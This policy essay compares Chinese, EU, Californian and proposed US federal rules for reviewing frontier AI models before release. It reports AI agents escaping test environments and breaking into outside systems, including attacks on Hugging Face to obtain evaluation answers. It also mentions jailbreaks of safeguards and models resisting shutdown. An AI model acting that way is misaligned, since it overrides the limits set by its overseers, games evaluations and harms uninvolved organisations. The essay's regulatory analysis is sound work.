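China's AI industry has grown under compulsory review, which is good evidence that such review doesn't stop growth. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, about 2.4 times as many as a year earlier (Cao, 2026, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*). In the first half of 2026, 55,000 new generative AI companies appeared, 28% more than in the same period of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*). Chinese developers also make the strongest open-weight models.

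China's experience is much weaker evidence that review does little harm, because nobody can observe how fast the industry would have grown without it. Peltzman could compare the years before and after the 1962 drug law, but China's rule took effect when its chatbot industry had barely begun. Chinese companies also face little foreign competition at home, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots. If all domestic companies have to wait two months for review, none of them loses customers to a rival that skipped the wait.

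China's rules delayed some early releases. Baidu announced its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Many companies had to wait longer, since the regulator had accepted filings for only 64 services by the end of that year.

China's tests also differ from the ones that advocates of frontier AI review want. A company can fix many politically unacceptable answers with keyword filters and more training. Showing that a model's safeguards will withstand skilled hackers is harder, so a review of those safeguards might take longer than two months, or more models might fail it.

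In the invented example from drug approval, a 60-day wait costs users $3 billion and is worthwhile if the chance of a dangerous model is above 6%. That threshold assumes review has a 50% chance of catching the fault. A review that doesn't test for hacking or biological weapons has almost no chance of catching those dangers, so the delay gives very little protection against them.

Some Chinese experts want to fill that gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. People from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the report, which does not represent official policy.

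### Does review lead to censorship?

China's filing rule serves censorship. The state decides which political answers are acceptable, and a company that disagrees cannot launch. Users' anonymity is also limited. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains that providers of synthetic-media services must verify users' identities, for example by phone or ID number.

China's example does not show that every compulsory review will become a tool of censorship. China bans much of the same content on ordinary websites, and would probably censor chatbots even without a filing system. Its rule also openly includes political content in the test. If a law let officials test only for hacking and weapons, and let companies challenge their decisions in an independent court, officials would find it much harder to demand political changes.

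Still, the Chinese case shows that a power to block launches is well suited to censorship. Publishing the rules of the secret American framework would help, because outsiders could see whether officials were going beyond them. But publication does not help when the rules themselves require censorship, as they do in China, where companies can read their pass marks in a public standard.

### What European law requires of developers

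The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. When it does so, the developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk.

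Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces the developer's main duties, which are to test the model using up-to-date methods, including attempts to defeat its safeguards, and to assess and reduce its risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation among those risks, whereas the American order covers only hacking.

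A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

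The code's text, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, asks a developer to work through these steps:

1. Identify the model's possible risks and describe how each could lead to harm.
2. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be.
3. Compare the results with risk levels the developer has defined in advance, leaving a margin for error.
4. Release the model only if the developer judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it has to strengthen the safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then assess it again.
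5. Send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report that includes the test results and the reasons for going ahead.

The developer must submit the report by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full version can arrive up to 15 business days later, provided the developer sends its main reasons without delay. Officials may therefore first read the evidence after people have started using the model. The Act does not require approval before release, and the code does not give the AI Office a waiting period in which to object.

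This avoids most of the harm from delay, but the company decides whether its own product is safe enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions about similar models. The code requires outside evaluators in many cases, and it asks companies, after launch, to give some of them free access to a version with the fewest safeguards. This access would help find flaws like those Amazon found in Claude Fable 5, though not necessarily before the public had the model.

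### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce risks. Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company that refuses such a request. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

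Under a regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the European Commission must hear a company's side before fining it. The Commission can also start a formal dialogue before requesting a model's withdrawal. Its paper *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls less formal technical talks the "first tool of choice". This process is far more orderly than the June letter to Anthropic, but it would be slow in an emergency unless officials skipped the dialogue, which the AI Act allows.

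By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had used its power to restrict or recall a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

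Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes before release, because the Act exempts research and these incidents happened during testing. Officials could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. If that argument fails, the Act would do little to address one of the clearest dangers of 2026.

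The incidents also revealed a problem with relying on companies to report their own failures. OpenAI filed a report with the EU after its agents hijacked a German wiki, but outside researchers had discovered the breakout. Under the code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach from when it learns that its model was involved, so the five days never start if the company doesn't find out.

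The EU AI Office has 145 staff, with 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The safety team is much smaller than the technical staff of UK AISI, which has no enforcement duties.

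### Why some AI products reach Europe late

Europeans have often waited longer than Americans for AI products. The best-known delays have explanations other than the AI Act, though critics of European regulation sometimes blame it.

| Product | First public launch | EU launch | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | Unclear |
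| Meta AI, an assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |

Ireland's privacy regulator said in June 2023 that Google had not given it enough information about Bard. A year later, the regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta postponed its assistant in response. Italy also used privacy law to ban ChatGPT in 2023.

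Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. Apple's release dates are good evidence that this law was the main reason. The law applied to iPhone software but not Mac software, and in Europe, Mac users could get Apple Intelligence in October 2024, five months before iPhone users. If the AI Act or privacy law had been the obstacle, Apple should have delayed it on Macs too. This doesn't prove that the Digital Markets Act left Apple no choice, because Apple was also campaigning against the law.

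Some products have never become fully available in the EU. The licences for several of Meta's Llama models that handle images bar people and companies based in the EU from using the models directly. Meta cited unpredictable European regulation, and Axios reported in July 2024 that the company's concern was privacy law rather than the AI Act.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, after all four products in the table had reached Europe, so they could have caused those delays only if companies were being cautious about future rules. Any direct effect would have to appear in later launches. Claude Fable 5 reached allied countries within three days of its launch, and European law caused neither its shutdown in June nor the initial restriction of Claude Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. The Act may still make companies more cautious now that the Commission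 can fine them, but a few months of enforcement is too short a period to judge.

Europeans waited about eighteen months for Meta AI, compared with at most thirteen days for GPT-5.6. Most could use ChatGPT in the meantime, so they lost less than the length of the wait suggests. Still, an estimate of what European users lose to regulation should probably start with privacy and competition law.

### California's duty to publish

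California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks and update it at least once a year. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that they must also publish a transparency report by the time they launch a new model. This report summarises the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and any part that outside evaluators played.

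Developers also have to protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives it no power to test a model or stop a launch.

Publishing the report on launch day does not delay a release, and the leading developers were already publishing similar documents. California can now penalise a company for breaking its published commitments, which gives companies a reason to keep them but also to promise less.

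Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited". The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* considers the law's modest scope a strength, but says its value depends on whether the reports contain useful information.

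In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out such laws. In it, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note that dangers that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed, such as models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, have since been documented. They consider the law a critical first step because it produces evidence for later policies. But they conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates AI research. The state also has yet to decide basic matters, including how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and which incident reports to prioritise.

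This is informed advice about how to make SB 53 work, and does not measure whether the law has made any model safer. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and made the law similar to California's, though New York gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming among the states around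 published safety frameworks, though Congress may still override the state laws.

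## Bills in the US Congress: outside auditors, courts and a power to block

Several proposals in Congress would let a cabinet secretary or a court block the release of an AI model, which California cannot do. One would ban the most advanced AI outright.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives). On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025.

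Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the centrist think tank Third Way, proposes a plan. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Proposal | Who tests | Reason to block a model | Who can block it | Time limit | If the model passes | Appeal |
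|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors, who report at least every six months | Imminent risk of a catastrophe | Commerce secretary | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | It needs no clearance, and audits continue | Commerce hearing, then federal court |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Auditors licensed by CAISI, twice a year | – | Nobody has to decide before release | – | It needs no clearance | – |
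| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody before release | A serious incident has already happened | Homeland security secretary | None | There is no test to pass | Homeland security secretary, then federal appeals court |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | The developer refuses to take part | The bill itself bars the release | Until the developer takes part | The developer can release it | – |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe | Federal court, if Commerce asks | – | It needs no clearance | Commerce has to win in court first |
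| Third Way's plan | CAISI or licensed auditors, before launch | The model is not safe to release | CAISI, the auditors or Commerce, depending on the design | "Time-bound", with no length given | The developer can release it, and checks continue | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar ban | – | The system is superintelligent or has listed "precursor" traits | The bill itself bans it | – | – | – |

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In early September the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

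Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote that month (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators, including Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a separate bill. It would have made companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*) and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September those talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

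This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Casar has named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. A new official in the Commerce Department would license them after checking their methods and their independence from the AI industry. A developer would have to hire one if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

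The auditor would judge whether the company's safety rules, management and safeguards were good enough. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is roughly the comparison in the break-even formula from drug approval. Each auditor would propose its own way of measuring benefits and risk.

The auditor would not have to approve each model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026, so an auditor reporting every six months might cover all three in one report. The bill would require an extra report within seven days if the auditor decides that a new model has made its earlier findings wrong. The company would have to respond to the auditor's recommendations but not follow them, though Commerce could later make some of them compulsory through rules.

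Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as an autonomous cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. An auditor that found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the secretary.

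The secretary could first issue an order lasting up to 45 days, based on preliminary evidence. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within another 30. At the hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require new findings. Together the two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days before any renewal.

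This process is much more orderly than the letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June. Under it, Commerce would have had to explain the danger, tell Anthropic how to get the order lifted and inform Congress within three days. It would also have had to argue that Amazon's jailbreak threatened a catastrophe, which would have been hard if weaker models could write the same code.

But the bill does not let courts review a preliminary order until a final order replaces it, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. Fable 5's entire nineteen-day shutdown could therefore have happened under a preliminary order without a judge examining the evidence.

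The bill would also stop the government from using other laws, such as export controls, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent Commerce from using export controls as it did in June, unless officials gave a different reason, such as keeping the model away from Chinese spies.

The bill could become weaker over time because it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build dangerous models that fall below the threshold, and the bill would not cover them.

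### Bills that act after an incident or leave it to a judge

The FRONTIER Act takes its audits from the Great American AI Act, which would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected that earlier bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws, but with no end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets.

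The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their models. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after a "covered incident", such as a model resisting a shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. No answer within five days would count as a refusal, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

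*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two events to justify the bill, the restrictions on Anthropic's models and the Hugging Face break-in. The bill might not have covered either one. Anthropic's Fable 5 had not escaped anyone's control or hurt anyone. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test, and the bill excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". A court might decide that the exclusion ended when the model left the test environment, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by rewriting one sentence.

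Under Anthropic's draft, a federal judge would decide whether to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to prove that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. No other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The draft angered people who usually agree with Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audits. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that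 the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

After the June shutdown, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. But a two-day emergency order followed by a court hearing would protect the company almost as well and let officials act faster. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

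### One imagined model under two systems

Suppose a large developer plans to launch a model on 1 June. With its safeguards off, the model can break into a well-defended company network. The safeguards stop most attackers, but an outside expert gets past them after two days. The developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes its risk assessment and launches on 1 June. Suppose that on 10 June the auditor concludes that the model has made its last report wrong. The process then continues as follows:

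1. By 17 June the auditor sends a new report to the developer and Commerce.
2. By 24 June the developer tells the auditor what it will do.
3. By 1 July the auditor says whether that is enough.
4. By 8 July the developer sends Commerce its response and the auditor's opinion.

The model stays on sale throughout, unless Commerce decides that a catastrophe is imminent.

Under Third Way's plan, a reviewer has to decide before 1 June whether the model is safe to release. Suppose it fails because the expert got past the safeguards, and repairs and another test delay the launch by three weeks, to 22 June. At a hypothetical value of $50 million a day, users lose $1.05 billion. If the repairs halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster, the delay is worthwhile when the chance without them is above 2.1%.

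Either system could stop an extremely dangerous model. They differ most on models like this one, whose danger is serious but uncertain. They also differ on harmless models, because only Third Way's plan would make them wait for a review.

But Sexton does not say how good safeguards would have to be. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a reviewer who failed every model that an expert could jailbreak would block them all. A more lenient reviewer might let the imagined model launch on 1 June. No one could predict what the plan would do until Congress set a pass mark or told an agency to set one.

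### The case for a mandatory rule

A company that delays a release for more safety testing can lose business to competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers would each be willing to spend $50 million on another month of testing. If only one of them waits, it also loses $200 million in business to the other, so neither can afford to wait alone. A law that made both wait would remove that loss. Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed California's law, warning that without legal duties, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes.

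Companies sometimes act cautiously despite competition. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and pulled GPT-6.1. But these decisions depended on the judgement of a few executives at companies that could withstand a delay.

Sexton notes that developers can walk away from voluntary testing at any time, unlike companies in similarly dangerous industries. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government standards, independent audits and stronger state laws where states want them.

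Anthropic's position changed quickly. In June, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing, and Quartz (2026) quotes the accompanying argument that it was time to go "beyond transparency" to binding regulation. The company wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Four months later, its draft bill required the risk to be imminent and required the Commerce Department to go to court. The June shutdown may explain the change, but a safety policy that depends on companies' goodwill has to work even when their positions change.

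Sexton's third argument is that the government already blocks models, but without rules. A statute could apply the same evidence requirements and rights to every developer. Sexton compares Fable 5's treatment with GPT-5.5's, but GPT-5.6 is a better comparison because it went on sale despite repeated jailbreaks.

This is the strongest of the three arguments because it does not depend on how dangerous AI is. Even someone who thinks the danger is small should prefer a published procedure to an order that arrives by letter without warning. But the argument supports limiting emergency orders by law more than it supports testing every model before release. The FRONTIER Act would set those limits without requiring such testing.

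### The case against approval before release

Critics of mandatory approval often accept that AI needs some oversight. Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Kicking the Tires*, argued in the Economist in April for a "light touch" rather than laissez-faire. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that government-overseen private bodies certify developers who volunteer. In return, those developers would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

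The critics' first worry is that large companies would shape the rules and comply with them more easily than small ones. The FRONTIER Act reduces that problem by requiring auditors only for the largest developers. But a smaller company could release an equally dangerous model without an auditor, although Commerce could still issue an emergency order against it. Neither auditors nor emergency orders would do much about a Chinese company that had already published its model's weights.

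Auditors can come under the industry's influence too, because the companies they audit pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments, and many of the ratings were far too high. The FRONTIER Act's licences help guard against this, because Commerce would have to revoke the licence of an auditor that was no longer independent. But the bill also protects auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so a careless auditor could lose its licence but would not have to pay the victims.

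Speed is another worry. Sexton concedes that agencies such as the FDA can take years to act, while companies release new AI models every few months. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire an auditor, so audits might begin about eighteen months after the bill became law. But the emergency power would apply immediately.

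Critics also object to vague standards. "Safe to release" could mean almost anything, and nobody can calculate precisely whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Officials could use such a standard to block or approve nearly any model, depending on how cautious or friendly they are. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, sees the FRONTIER Act's lack of fixed technical standards as a strength because good practice changes quickly. Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed auditors, also expects competing auditors to improve their methods. Both have a point about testing methods, but flexible methods do not require a vague pass mark. Commerce could publish a few specific tests each year and change them as models improve.

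Legal liability would avoid most delays because a company could launch whenever it liked, but it would have to pay for any harm it caused. The company knows its model best and would have a strong reason to test it. But no company could pay for the worst disasters. A developer worth $40 billion that risked causing $100 billion in harm would have a financial reason to take only the precautions that $40 billion in harm would justify. Victims of a hacker might also struggle to prove which model the hacker had used. Compulsory insurance would help with the first problem, because an insurer would charge more for a dangerous launch. Liability is therefore a good remedy for ordinary harms but a poor substitute for review of the rare catastrophes that worry advocates most.

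The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, Reason reports. It rejects the premise of all these arguments, that some test could show when an advanced model is safe enough. A ban would avoid having to set a pass mark for superintelligence, but it would still need a clear definition of the "precursor" traits. Reason argues that the bill would make some of today's AI illegal.

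### Whether blocking a model restricts free speech

The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the American government to impose a prior restraint, which stops speech before anyone has heard it. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short, fixed time, and to go to court and prove their case if they wanted to block a film. It also required a prompt court ruling.

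Courts applied these ideas to software in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption programs and treated posting one on the internet as an export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of such a program. In Bernstein v. US Department of Justice (1999), a panel of appeals judges ruled two to one that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules lacked the Freedman protections. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

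Two other cases were less favourable to publishers. In Karn v. US Department of State (1996), a federal court in Washington upheld controls on a disk of encryption code, even though anyone could export the book containing the same code. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but said that judges must also consider what the code can do. The encryption cases give developers a serious argument but do not settle the question.

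Model weights are less like speech than Bernstein's code was. Programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but nobody can read a model's billions of numbers that way. Even the judges who ruled for Bernstein said that much software was not expressive. But researchers share weights so that others can study them, and a rule against publishing weights looks much like the rule Bernstein challenged.

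A company that hosts a model sells a service and publishes nothing, so the government could argue that it was regulating what a machine does, as it regulates cars. Users could reply that they have a right to receive information and that officials were blocking the model because of the content of its answers. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Higher courts have not yet decided the issue.

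If this reasoning is right, the government would find it harder to block the publication of weights than the launch of a hosted service. That would be unfortunate for safety, because a check before release matters most for published weights.

Some of the proposals would be more vulnerable in court than others. Anthropic's draft comes closest to satisfying Freedman because Commerce would have to prove its case to a judge before blocking anything. The FRONTIER Act sets firm deadlines but lets Commerce block a model for weeks before a court can review the evidence. Its requirement that a catastrophe be imminent would help the government, since judges are more willing to accept a restraint that prevents immediate and severe harm. Third Way's plan would be the hardest to defend for published weights, because every developer would need permission to publish and the plan sets no deadline or right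 of appeal. Congress could reduce the legal risk by adding a deadline and a right of appeal.

### Harm before release

A check at launch cannot prevent harm a model does while its developer is still testing it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a hacking evaluation, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the escaped model as a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's agents also escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems.

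These incidents are strong evidence against relying only on a release check. The victims had no contract with the developers and had never used the models. A longer review could increase this danger, because testers would spend more time running a powerful model with its safeguards off. Government testers face the same risk, as UK AISI's incident showed.

The incidents do not show that release checks are useless. An escape during testing may affect a few organisations, while a released model is available to millions of people, some of whom want to misuse it. An escape is also a good reason to examine the model more closely before launch.

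The FRONTIER Act deals with this problem better than the other House bills. Its auditors would examine how companies use models internally, and large developers would normally send Commerce a summary of the risks from that use every three months. Developers would have to report losing control of a model within 72 hours, and Commerce could suspend development as well as release. In *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026), Trahan said the Hugging Face attack could be the first in a series of escalating accidents.

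Third Way's plan calls for evaluations throughout development, but its power to block applies to public release. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies also want models examined before companies use them internally. That could be expensive, since developers try many versions they never sell. A cheaper first step would be to inspect the test environment. Before a developer or government agency gave a model hacking tasks with its safeguards off, an outside engineer would confirm that the model could not reach the internet and that someone could shut it down. The check might take a day and would not delay the public launch if it happened early in development.
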